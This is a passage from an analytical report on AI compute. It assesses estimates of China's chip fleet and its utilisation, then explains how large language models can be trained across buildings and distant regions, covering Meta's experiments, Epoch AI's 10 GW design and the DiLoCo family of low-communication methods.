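The 55% allows for low demand at night, spare capacity for busy periods, and time that chips spend waiting for data. The 2,336 hours come from assuming that a training cluster runs for four months a year and is in use 80% of that time.

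Business use is the largest category of serving, at about 50,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk starts from OpenAI's statement that around 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. Serving that minimum usage would take 41,000 H100-equivalents, at 800,000 tokens per H100-equivalent per hour. ChinaTalk then adds guesses for other American companies and takes 40% of the total as its estimate for China. It is least confident about its figure of 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

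In a comment at ChinaTalk, a reader compares the serving estimate with an official count of 140 trillion tokens a day. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, that traffic would need 7.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of the entire fleet. The estimated 237,000 for serving could handle it only if each processed about 30 times as many tokens. That is conceivable if many of the counted tokens take little compute, since chips read a prompt much faster than they write an answer, and small models need much less arithmetic. But at that higher rate, the estimate of 50,000 for business use would fall below 2,000. The serving total may be about right, but the official traffic figure doesn't confirm it.

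The training estimate starts from DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. ChinaTalk multiplies this by 1.5 because it suspects that Chinese laboratories understate their compute. It then estimates the yearly needs of five major laboratories, ten smaller ones, five state and military-related developers, and makers of video, image and driving models. The total is 298 million chip-hours, or about 70 DeepSeek-V3 runs at the adjusted size.

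The result depends heavily on the assumption that the clusters train for only four months a year. If they trained all year at the same 80%, about 43,000 H100-equivalents would be enough. ChinaTalk says that idle training clusters may switch to serving users. If they do, its minimum installed base counts some chips twice.

On the other hand, ChinaTalk's figure of 298 million hours for all of China may be too low. OpenAI began 2025 with about 386,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that hardware, used for research and development for a full year, would provide 1.7 billion hours, more than five times ChinaTalk's figure, and OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled during the year. Although Chinese developers may train with much less, ChinaTalk's estimate includes only about 50 million hours for research beyond the production runs and their overhead, while experiments take most of the research compute at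 OpenAI.

A more basic problem is that ChinaTalk's last step divides 558,000 installed chips by 20%, which it defines as the share of all China's chips in use at a given moment. By its own assumptions, many of the 558,000 are idle. The number in use would be 271,000, made up of 237,000 for serving and an average of 34,000 for training. Dividing that by 20% gives a fleet of 1.4 million, about half of ChinaTalk's answer.

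The calculation does reach 2.8 million if the 20% means the share of chips in clusters that are ready for work. But four-fifths of the fleet would then be in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. That is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's own supply count, because Chinese firms rent more than a third of those chips abroad and presumably use them.

The figure of 128,000 H100-equivalents estimates what Chinese developers use, not the most they could assemble, so it isn't a limit on Chinese training. That hardware is also split among developers. Divided evenly among the five major laboratories alone, it would give each about 26,000 H100-equivalents.

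### Filling and pooling the idle centres

Idle centres may not stay idle. Sixth Tone compares them with the fibre-optic cables that American companies laid in the 1990s. By some estimates, 85 to 95% of that fibre was unused after the dot-com crash, but it later carried traffic for Google, Facebook and Netflix. The comparison is weaker for chips because they lose value faster. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so chips that sit idle for two years end up meeting a much smaller share of a frontier developer's needs.

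Growing demand could fill the centres sooner. If China's need for serving grew fivefold, as one of ChinaTalk's scenarios for 2026 assumes, serving alone would keep about 1.2 million H100-equivalents running at any moment. Utilisation would be much higher, but fewer chips would be free for training.

The government is also trying to consolidate computing capacity. By late 2024, the planning agency had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centres, with possible exceptions for those using Huawei chips in the programme's eight hubs. By March 2026, those hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity, according to CGTN. A national platform had connected 1,370 of the official total of 1,880 EFLOPS by then, up from 857 three months earlier.

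Connecting a centre to the platform doesn't make it available to a training run. At the end of 2025, the platform could send work to only about a ninth of the capacity it monitored. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* names network delay and mixed hardware as the main hurdles to a single national service. A government plan translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set a 2025 target of keeping delay between hub clusters to at most 1.5 times the theoretical minimum. Better links and scheduling help a customer find a free centre, but using several centres for one synchronised job is much harder.

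China now has some very large blocks of compute, which is the best argument against treating its compute as hopelessly scattered. In June 2026 the industry ministry counted 52 AI computing facilities with more than 10,000 chips each. Not all of them are large by frontier standards, since 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs amount to about 7,600 H100-equivalents, less than half what Meta used for Llama 405B. But Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that one campus in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents, probably in Huawei chips, and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. In July 2026 the Chinese computer maker Sugon exhibited the Dawning 8000, which China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes as China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI chips.

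A few companies also control much more than their rivals. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data centre capacity and rents nearly all of that space. Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may be the user of the Ulanqab campus. The capacity estimate includes space for ordinary servers, so it doesn't show how many AI chips ByteDance has. Still, a company of this size could plan a large run without waiting for the government to pool idle chips. The fragmentation matters most for smaller developers and for anyone who uses the national total to predict the size of China's largest run.

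### Europe's seven gigafactories

The European Union would spread its largest AI centres over separate sites from the start. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. If the money were split equally, each would get about €4.3 billion, well below the $8.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the Ulanqab campus at its present size.

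Seven sites could serve seven groups of researchers and companies at once without leaving any chips idle. But a developer that wanted all the chips for one model could use only about a seventh of them at a time, unless the operators could make the sites work as a single cluster.

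## Running one synchronised job across buildings and regions

Splitting a synchronised run between sites doesn't change the arithmetic, but some of the data the chips exchange at every step has to travel over long fibre links. Meta has run single jobs on about 100,000 GPUs spread over several buildings. There is much less public evidence of runs across sites hundreds of kilometres apart, although calculations suggest they are feasible with enough fibre.

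### Why builders spread out

The main reason to spread a training job across sites is power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* allows about 200 kW for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, including cooling and other overheads. At that rate, a 1 GW campus could hold about 370,000 chips. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

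Large grid connections are also slow, with US requests for 200 MW or more taking over 55 months to process. Even the country's highest-capacity transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Utilities worry that a large customer might go bankrupt or need less power than it ordered, so they may prefer several smaller contracts in different regions. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* cites land and power as the reasons for building its second Fairwater AI data centre so far from the first. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) also lists cooling.

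Companies can still build larger single sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A single campus is simpler to build, run and get permits for, so Epoch AI expects companies to secure as much power as they can in one place and link distant sites only when they have no better option.

Linking buildings is harder to avoid than linking regions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a paper from Meta, treats it as inevitable that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs will occupy several buildings.

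### Two sites and a trillion parameters

Suppose two sites each train a copy of a trillion-parameter model and combine their gradients at every step. At two bytes per gradient, the full set of gradients is 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Each site adds up the gradients from its own chips and sends the total to the other site, so 2 TB travels in each direction.

| Bandwidth in each direction | Time to send 2 TB | Added delay over 1,000 km |
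| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 Gb/s | 640 s | 0.005 s |
| 100 Gb/s | 160 s | 0.005 s |
| 400 Gb/s | 40 s | 0.005 s |
| 10 Tb/s | 1.6 s | 0.005 s |

Light takes about 5 µs to travel a kilometre in fibre, so 1,000 km adds 5 ms each way. Even at 10 Tb/s, that delay is only 0.3% of the transfer time for this exchange, so bandwidth matters far more than distance.

If a step takes 10 seconds to compute and none of the exchange overlaps with computation, the 10 Tb/s link lengthens the step to 11.6 seconds and lowers MFU by 14%. With the 25 Gb/s link, the step would take 650 seconds and the chips would be idle 98% of the time. Overlapping could hide most of a 1.6-second exchange but hardly any of a 640-second one, so sites with such a slow link would have to synchronise less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a method for doing this.

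Delay becomes a problem when a step has many exchanges and the chips have to wait for each one. The 100-layer model described earlier needs 3,200 all-reduces per step for tensor parallelism in its feed-forward blocks alone. If each one crossed 1,000 km, the delay would add at least 16 seconds to every step, however much bandwidth the link had. Pipeline parallelism falls between these two cases. A 59 MB transfer takes 1.2 ms at 50 GB/s, and 1,000 km of fibre would raise that to 6.2 ms, but the chips can work on other microbatches in the meantime.

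### Meta's jobs across buildings

Li and colleagues give the most detailed public account of synchronised training across buildings. Meta trained Llama 3 in one building, but since the pretraining of Llama 4 it has run jobs on about 100,000 GPUs across several buildings.

The buildings exchange only data-parallel traffic, so just 11.3% of all traffic crosses between them. The 99th-percentile delay is 85 µs between buildings and 40 µs within one. Switches flag congestion on fewer than 0.01% of the packets that cross between buildings. Li and colleagues report high GPU utilisation but don't give an MFU, so their results don't show how much speed Meta loses by training across buildings.

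*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes a similar layout, in which each copy of the model stays within one building. Oversubscription between the buildings is 1:2.8, the same as between zones inside a building, so crossing to another building adds delay but doesn't further reduce bandwidth per chip.

Meta expects future jobs to need millions of GPUs in regions that may be more than 200 km apart, so Li and colleagues also tested worse networks. They connected clusters of H100s through optical equipment and spools of fibre up to 500 km long, and switched off some links to create a bottleneck. They left 16 of the 48 links between two clusters running for an oversubscription of 1:4, eight for 1:8 and four for 1:16.

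The researchers trained a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 128 of these H100s, and a 17-billion-parameter dense model (one without experts) on 64 H100s in a separate cluster, where software limited the bandwidth. They used the long fibre only to time individual exchanges, so the study doesn't include a training run over 500 km. They simulated larger jobs packet by packet, using settings copied from the 100,000-GPU job.

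### Data or pipeline parallelism on the long link

The main choice is whether to send data-parallel or pipeline traffic over the slowest link. Earlier studies of long-distance training mostly favoured pipeline parallelism. Li and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the model and the batch.

For the dense model, data and pipeline parallelism performed about equally up to an oversubscription of 1:4, but data parallelism was 28% faster at 1:16. For the mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster at 1:16. These percentages seem to be reductions in step time, because Li and colleagues report another result as both 54% and a 2.19-fold speedup. If so, 49% faster means each step took about half as long.

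This is because the two kinds of traffic grow differently. Data parallelism sends gradients, so its traffic depends on the number of parameters. For each layer of a dense model, Li and colleagues count about 4H² + 3HF gradient values, where H is the hidden size and F is the width of the feed-forward block. In a mixture-of-experts model, the second term becomes 3H × (width of one expert) × (number of experts). Batch size doesn't appear in either formula because the gradients from any number of microbatches add up to one set of the same size.

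Pipeline parallelism sends H numbers per token each time the token's activations cross the link, and another H when the gradients come back. This traffic grows with the number of microbatches but not the number of experts, because a layer passes on one set of activations per token however many experts it contains.

Gradients are therefore the smaller load when

parameters < hidden size × tokens per batch × crossings per token in each direction.

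The number of crossings depends on the pipeline schedule. Developers often give each pipeline stage several separate chunks of the model to reduce idle time. Suppose the first half of the stages is in one building and the second half in another. With one chunk per stage, a token's activations cross once and its gradients cross back once. With four chunks per stage, activations go through the whole chain of stages four times, so they cross to the second building four times and return three times. The gradients follow the same path in reverse, which brings the total to seven crossings in each direction.

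DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 685 billion parameters and a hidden size of 7,168. According to Epoch AI, its largest batch was 63 million tokens. The table shows how much data would have crossed in each direction per step if DeepSeek had split the run between two buildings, assuming two bytes per number.

| Case | Data parallelism | Pipeline, one chunk per stage | Pipeline, four chunks per stage |
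| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4 TB | 0.9 TB | 6.3 TB |
| Twice the batch | 1.4 TB | 1.8 TB | 12.6 TB |
| Twice as many experts | about 2.7 TB | 0.9 TB | 6.3 TB |

Tests with smaller batches fit this pattern. The 28% advantage for data parallelism was measured with a batch of 176 sequences, divided into 44 microbatches. Li and colleagues found that the two methods performed equally well at 88 sequences, and that pipeline parallelism did better with even smaller batches.

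The differences may be much smaller at full scale. In the simulation of Meta's 100,000-GPU job with a dense model, pipeline parallelism was at most 6.6% slower, even with four times the usual oversubscription. Pipeline parallelism also did worse when the simulation spread the same job over more buildings, because more pairs of neighbouring stages had to communicate between buildings.

### Hiding and reducing the traffic

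The timing of transfers matters as well as their volume. Chips can exchange most of the gradients while the backward pass is still running. That pass ends with the first layer, so only the first layer's exchange has no computation left to overlap with. A pipeline, by contrast, may have to wait for transfers many times in a step.

If the backward pass takes two-thirds of a 10-second step in the trillion-parameter example, the sites have nearly seven seconds to exchange 16 trillion bits, which requires about 2.4 Tb/s. In practice, the link would need somewhat more bandwidth, because the last gradients become available only at the end of the pass.

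Engineers can also reduce the amount of data that crosses the link. The two-site example already assumes that each site combines its own gradients first. A single ring through all the chips at both sites would send nearly 4 TB over the link in each direction, because each chip in a ring sends about twice as much data as the gradients contain.

Li and colleagues tested this hierarchical exchange with four copies of the dense model in two groups. Each group added up its gradients, and the two group leaders then exchanged the totals. The leaders needed memory for a complete set of gradients, so the researchers had to cut the microbatch from four sequences to two. At moderate oversubscription, the smaller microbatches made training slightly slower than with the ordinary method. At 1:16 oversubscription, the hierarchical exchange was 6.8% faster. Li and colleagues expect the extra memory to matter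 less in very large jobs, where limits on the batch size will probably force microbatches down to one sequence anyway.

Changing the pipeline schedule offers a similar saving. Meta's usual schedule returns to the first stage after each pass, so with two chunks per stage the forward pass makes three crossings. An alternative schedule goes through the stages in order and then in reverse, which makes two crossings. It takes more computing time, so it was slower on good networks, but it became faster beyond 1:8.

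Li and colleagues built an optimiser, ScaleAcross Explorer, to search such combinations. Their headline speedup of up to 65% over Meta's production configuration comes from the 17-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs. In the simulated 100,000-GPU job, where Meta's engineers had already chosen the best method for the long link, the optimiser saved only 1 to 8%.

### Delay and packet loss over longer distances

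Long fibre reduces the throughput of small messages most. Li and colleagues give the upper limit on throughput as message size divided by delay. Over 500 km the delay is 2.5 ms, so if a chip waits for each 8 MB message to arrive before sending another, it can't exceed 3.2 GB/s, even on a 50 GB/s connection. A 2 GB message takes 40 ms to send at full speed, so the same delay adds only about 6%. In the fibre tests, exchange times mostly rose linearly with distance. The exception was a 2 GB all-reduce among 16 GPUs, which needed manual tuning beyond 100 km.

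In the simulated dense job, raising the delay between buildings from 50 µs to 1,000 µs (about 200 km of fibre) made steps 7% longer when data parallelism ran over the long link and 10% longer when pipeline parallelism did. These slowdowns would reduce an MFU of 40% to about 37% and 36%, respectively.

Data parallelism can be more sensitive to latency than pipeline parallelism. In another simulation, each data-parallel group had 1,024 GPUs and the chips made 62 group exchanges per step. Dividing each exchange among so many GPUs made the individual messages small, and at 1,000 µs of latency, data parallelism slowed down much more than pipeline parallelism. A configuration like this would need fewer, larger messages, and adding bandwidth would help little.

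Packet loss makes the effect of delay worse. Networks divide data into packets of a few kilobytes, and some never arrive. Meta's loss rate between regions is more than 20 times the rate inside its buildings. The usual recovery method on these networks, called Go-Back-N, resends the missing packet and everything sent after it. The sender keeps transmitting until it receives notice of the loss, so a longer delay means more data to resend. On a 50 GB/s connection, one lost packet can mean resending about 5 MB if the delay is 50 µs each way, or about 100 MB if it is 1,000 µs.

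On a network without packet loss, raising the delay from 50 to 1,000 µs made training steps 7% longer with data parallelism and 10% longer with pipeline parallelism. With 0.02% packet loss, the same increase in delay made steps 30% and 93% longer, which would reduce an MFU of 40% to about 31% and 21%, respectively. A link's distance and bandwidth are therefore not enough to predict how well it will work for training.

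For distances beyond about 20 km, Li and colleagues suggest sending redundant data so that the receiver can rebuild a lost packet without waiting for another copy. Network cards may also need different settings. When a sender spreads packets over many routes to avoid congestion, one common Nvidia card can track only 512 packets in transit per connection, or about 2 MB. At a delay of 1,000 µs, that limits each connection to 16 Gb/s. With up to four connections between each pair of GPUs, spreading packets was as much as 11% slower at that delay than keeping each flow on one route, but it was faster at 50 µs.

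### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI examined whether a far larger run could be spread over the eastern United States. Its design puts data centres next to 23 gas power plants with spare capacity and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of fibre. The data centres would have about 3.7 million GPUs in total, enough to train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens in about 100 days at an MFU of 30%. Four trillion of the parameters would be active for each token.

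The calculation goes in four steps:

1. Epoch extrapolates from earlier research to a largest useful batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.
2. At two bytes each, the gradients come to 1.15 million billion bits. Sites send them both ways round the ring at once, so each link carries roughly that amount in each direction.
3. At 6 Pb/s (6,000 Tb/s), the transfer takes about 190 ms. Going round the ring adds 24 ms of delay.
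4. The total is about 220 ms, or less than 5% of the step. If none of it overlapped with computation, a 100-day run would take at most five more days.

Epoch estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for fibre and its installation and $120 million for switches. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion, and the computing racks would cost over $150 billion.

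Epoch's itemised costs don't include the optical transceivers that send and receive the light. At 800 Gb/s per channel, each link needs 7,500 of them at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. If they cost $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion. The network would then cost more than nine times Epoch's estimate, but still less than 2% of the total cost, so the conclusion that the network is affordable still holds.

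The result is more sensitive to the batch size. If the largest useful batch were a quarter of Epoch's estimate, each step would take only 1.2 seconds, but the gradients would be just as large. The exchange would then take 18% as long as the computation, although overlapping the two could hide part of that time. More bandwidth would shorten the exchange, since the fibre itself adds only 24 ms.

Epoch also assumes that errors on the fibre will cause only about one resend per exchange, adding about 1 ms. At the 0.02% loss rate in Meta's simulation, the same exchange would lose about 7 million packets of 4 KB. A dedicated network should lose far fewer, but to match Epoch's assumption, its operators would have to prevent almost all losses at overloaded switches as well as on the fibre.

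Power may be harder to arrange than the network. The 23 plants have a combined spare capacity of 10.03 GW, which leaves almost no margin, and Epoch considers it unlikely that these particular plants could supply that much. The list gives a rough estimate of the region's unused generating capacity, but the plants are not ready sites. Spreading a run across 23 sites also makes interruptions more likely. If each site were available 99% of the time and outages were independent, all 23 would be available at once only 79% of the time.

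The design is a good argument that distance alone doesn't rule out a synchronised run of this size. But it is only a calculation, and its network would carry far more data than any network developers have publicly described using for training.

### Runs that have crossed sites

Google was an early example. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told DCD, a data centre trade publication, that the company had trained Gemini Ultra "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". He didn't disclose the number of locations, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the distances between them are also unclear. Epoch AI reports that Google later used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and suspects there were two to four.

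OpenAI also used multiple clusters to train GPT-4.5, a frontier model. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that this was necessary because the compute they needed "was not available as part of one cluster". He gave no distances, link speeds or efficiency figures in the quoted remarks, and the clusters may have been on the same campus.

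OpenAI engineers have said more about networks within a single data centre. StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026), a transcript of a company podcast, covers a protocol that spreads traffic over many routes and quickly avoids failed links. One engineer explains that the most congested link determines how fast all the GPUs can work. In a run across regions, the most congested link would often be the long-distance one.

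The clearest public example of long-distance training is a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. The model's gradients take up 680 GB in 16-bit form, about a third of the amount in the two-site example. Epoch doesn't say how fast the training ran or whether Nvidia completed a full run.

Palak, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training*, report training over long-distance links up to 17 times faster than earlier designs, with GPU utilisation of up to 94%. The speedup is relative to other long-distance designs, and the utilisation includes serving users during gaps in the training, which could account for most of the gain in utilisation. Neither number therefore shows how close the system comes to the performance of a single site.

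### Microsoft's and China's long-distance networks

Microsoft has built the most prominent American network. Its Atlanta data centre began operating in October 2025 and connects directly to the Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year for its AI wide-area network. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed deals worth over $10 billion with fibre companies. That is about 25 times Epoch's estimate for the 10 GW network, though the deals may also cover ordinary cloud traffic.

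The two sites are about 1,000 km apart in a straight line, so the delay is at least 5 ms each way. Microsoft describes them as working together to train new models, but its two accounts don't include the bandwidth between the sites or the name of any model trained across both. Mark Russinovich, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, said at the time that developers needed to be able to train across regions and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Microsoft also intends to use the network to distribute many kinds of AI work among its sites, so it can be useful even without a training run that spans both.

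China's claims are more specific but harder to assess. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data centre services company Introl, relays Chinese and other press reports about the Future Network Test Facility, a national research network that began operating in December 2025. The network spans about 2,000 km and connects 40 cities with 55,000 km of fibre. According to the reports, data centres joined by the network reach 98% of the efficiency of a single one.

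Liu Yunjie, the project's director, said that a training step for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 16 seconds on the network and would take over 20 seconds longer without it. Over 500,000 steps, that saves about 116 days. But Liu compared the network with a worse one, not with a single site, so the comparison doesn't support the 98% figure. Introl doesn't say how many chips took part, where they were, what data crossed between them or how anyone measured efficiency.

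In another of Liu's examples, the network carried 72 TB from a radio telescope in under 1.6 hours, or about 100 Gb/s. At that rate, a site could send the 16-bit gradients of a model with 100 billion parameters (200 GB) in 16 seconds. A model several times larger would need a faster link, compressed gradients or a different way of dividing the work. The network may well have faster links than the telescope test used. The claim that the same transfer would take 699 days on the regular internet implies a connection of only about 10 Mb/s, which is slower than many home connections.

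The Chinese network evidently exists and can move large amounts of data over long distances. The reported figures aren't enough to show that anyone has used it to train a large model across 2,000 km at 98% efficiency, and they give no basis for counting the chips in its 40 cities as one training cluster.

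## Training across distant sites that synchronise rarely

Two sites whose link is too slow for synchronous training can work on one model if each trains alone for many steps and they combine their results occasionally. This approach, called low-communication training, cuts the traffic between sites by a factor of tens or hundreds, but the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* that the drift gets worse when sites train on different kinds of data, do unequal amounts of work or receive updates late.

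Much of the current work builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which a Google DeepMind team introduced in 2023.

### DiLoCo's two-level update

Each site holds a full copy of the model. One round of training goes as follows:

1. All sites start from the same weights (the model's parameters).
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for H steps with an ordinary optimiser, usually AdamW. The sites send each other nothing during this time.
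3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The result is its "outer gradient".
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update the starting weights. Every site copies the new weights and begins the next round.

If a round starts from weights θ and site m ends it at θₘ, the site's outer gradient is Δₘ = θ − θₘ. With M sites, the average is Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M, and the new weights are OuterOpt(θ, Δ).

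Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. The simplest outer optimiser subtracts this average from 1.00 and gets 0.92, which is the average of the two sites' weights. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the weight has been falling for several rounds, it will end up below 0.92. The DeepMind team found that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

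Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism still run at every step, but only inside each site. Every site therefore needs enough chips to hold a complete copy of the model and train it at a reasonable speed. DiLoCo helps join large sites over poor links, but it doesn't make a very small site useful for training a very large model.

### The 640-second transfer, every 500 steps

The two sites in the earlier example needed 640 seconds to exchange 2 TB of gradients for a trillion-parameter model over a 25 Gb/s link. Outer gradients have one number per parameter, so at two bytes each they take just as long to send. If each step takes 20 seconds and the chips wait during every exchange, the cost depends on how often the sites exchange:

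| Exchange | Computing time between exchanges | Transfer time | Share of time the chips are idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step | 20 s | 640 s | 97% |
| Every 500 steps | 10,000 s | 640 s | 6% |
| Every 500 steps, at 4 bits per number | 10,000 s | 160 s | 1.6% |

The 500 steps match the original DiLoCo, which communicated 500 times less than fully synchronous training, according to the explanatory blog post *DiLoCo streaming low communication distributed LLM training*. Adding sites slightly increases the data each one sends. In a ring of n sites, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the outer gradients, so eight sites would need 1,120 seconds and the chips would be idle 10% of the time.

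Longer rounds would reduce the idle time further, but they would also give the copies more time to drift apart.

### Streaming DiLoCo's fragments

DiLoCo uses the link unevenly. In the example, traffic averages only 1.6 Gb/s, but the sites send nothing for almost three hours and then need as much bandwidth as possible. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, spreads out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them at different times.

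With 20 fragments, the two sites would exchange one every 25 steps, and each fragment would still synchronise once every 500 steps. A fragment would have 50 billion parameters and take 32 seconds to send.

The sites also keep training after sending their outer gradients for a fragment, and apply the result a few steps later. A two-step delay gives them 40 seconds, so the chips wouldn't have to wait for a 32-second transfer. The DeepMind team found that short delays barely affected quality.

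Streaming DiLoCo also compresses the outer gradients to four bits per number, which would cut each transfer to eight seconds. Four bits appears to be close to the lowest precision at which simple rounding works well. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports later tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, in which four bits raised the validation loss (the error on held-out data) by 0.09% compared with 16 bits, two bits by 32%, and one bit by 83%.

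Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to train at the same pace. If one site is slow, the others wait for it at the next exchange, and if one fails, training can stop everywhere.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes that requirement. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model and never waits for the others. A learner can be a whole site or part of one. A central "syncer" holds the shared weights. It runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips because it only combines weights and applies the outer optimiser.

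After every step, each learner sends the syncer its total step count and the number of steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due for an update, the syncer collects it from the learners that have reported, combines their versions, applies the outer optimiser and sends back the result. Each learner replaces its version of the fragment when the result arrives.

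With a **minimum quorum**, the syncer proceeds once at least K learners have reported, and gives missing learners a weight of zero. Google usually set K to 1, so a single working learner could keep the run going.

**Grace window.** A quorum of one would often leave out learners that were only slightly late, so the syncer waits a little longer if it has time. The spare time is

slack = τ × step time − (time to reach quorum + time to synchronise),

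where τ is the number of steps allowed for the exchange. With 20-second steps and τ = 2, the exchange has 40 seconds. If reaching quorum takes 5 seconds and synchronising takes 15, there are 20 seconds of slack. The syncer can use most of that to wait for more learners without delaying anyone.

**Token weighting.** Learners that have done more work count for more. The weight is

tokens × (tokens ÷ steps),

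counted since the learner's last update. Suppose learner A completes 24 steps of a million tokens each. Learner B is slower and completes only 20 such steps. Learner C has lost half its chips, so it completes 24 steps of half a million tokens. Their weights are in the ratio 24 : 20 : 6, which gives A 48% of the update, B 40% and C 12%. Halving the tokens per step cuts a learner's weight to a quarter, because both factors fall by half.

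A learner that has been away for a long time copies the weights and optimiser state from a healthy learner while the other learners keep training. In ordinary data parallelism, the whole run would have to wait while a returning group received data about three times the size of the model.

Small differences in timing can change which learners contribute to an update, so two runs with the same settings can turn out differently. The syncer logs the order of events, so engineers investigating a fault can replay the run and get exactly the same weights.

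Google's main experiments divide the model into 24 fragments and exchange one at every step, with τ = 2. Each fragment therefore synchronises every 24 steps, about 20 times as often as in the 500-step example. For the trillion-parameter model with 20-second steps, this would require 33 Gb/s in each direction at 16 bits per number, more than the 25 Gb/s link can carry. Using four bits per number would reduce the requirement to about 8 Gb/s.

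Other variants do without a central average. In Pluralis Research's *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, each worker averages its weights with only some of the others. The workers' copies of the model agree less closely, but a delayed or failed connection disrupts training less.

### A 12-billion-parameter run over four regions

Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the United States. Three were in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Douillard reports that the regions had only 2 to 5 Gb/s of bandwidth between them, which existing connections between data centres can supply.

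Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one data centre, and more than 20 times faster than conventional data parallelism over the same links. The researchers call the second comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. The gap was so wide because conventional data parallelism exchanges all the gradients at every step. By a rough calculation, that exchange would take 67 to 168 seconds among eight learners with a 12-billion-parameter model at these speeds. One fragment of the model averages about 8 billion bits and takes 1.6 to 4 seconds to send.

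Matching the speed of a single data centre is the more useful result. But this run mainly tested speed, and Google's detailed quality comparisons cover models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Google also calculated the bandwidth that a 5-billion-parameter model would need across eight data centres, with one-second steps and chips computing 95% of the time. Data parallelism would need 198 Gb/s, while Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gb/s, or 0.84 Gb/s with 4-bit compression. Douillard's chart shows only the 198 and 0.84 Gb/s figures. Exchanging data less often and overlapping the exchange with computation cuts the bandwidth about 60-fold, and compression cuts it by a further factor of four.

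### Adding chips during a run

Because learners are independent, an operator can add more whenever chips become free. Google tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model. Each run always had at least four learners and at times had 5, 6, 8 or 16, as could happen if other users needed fewer chips at night. All the runs used the same total computation and did half of it while the extra learners were present.

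| Extra chips while available | Training time, data parallelism | Training time, Decoupled DiLoCo | Ideal time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 300% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.625 |

Times are relative to a run without extra chips. The ideal assumes that added chips start work immediately and that connecting them causes no delay, so the time is 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ s, where s is the factor by which the extra chips temporarily increase speed. Decoupled DiLoCo matched the ideal in every case. Data parallelism was slower with 25 to 100% more chips than with no extra chips, because it had to pause whenever chips joined and then exchange gradients with them over slow links.

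Adding 300% more chips barely changed quality. The average score on text tests was 60.7 with them and 60.6 without, and the validation loss was 0.23% higher with them. The data-parallel runs were partly simulated, so the exact gap between the two methods is less certain than the finding that learners can join a run with little overhead.

### Mixing two generations of TPU

Google also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of its TPU chips, with four learners on each. The paper's text lists the chips as the TPU v5e and v5p, but its results table lists them as the v6e and v5p, as does Douillard's article. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of artificial variation.

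| Syncer setting | Goodput | Text average | Vision average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
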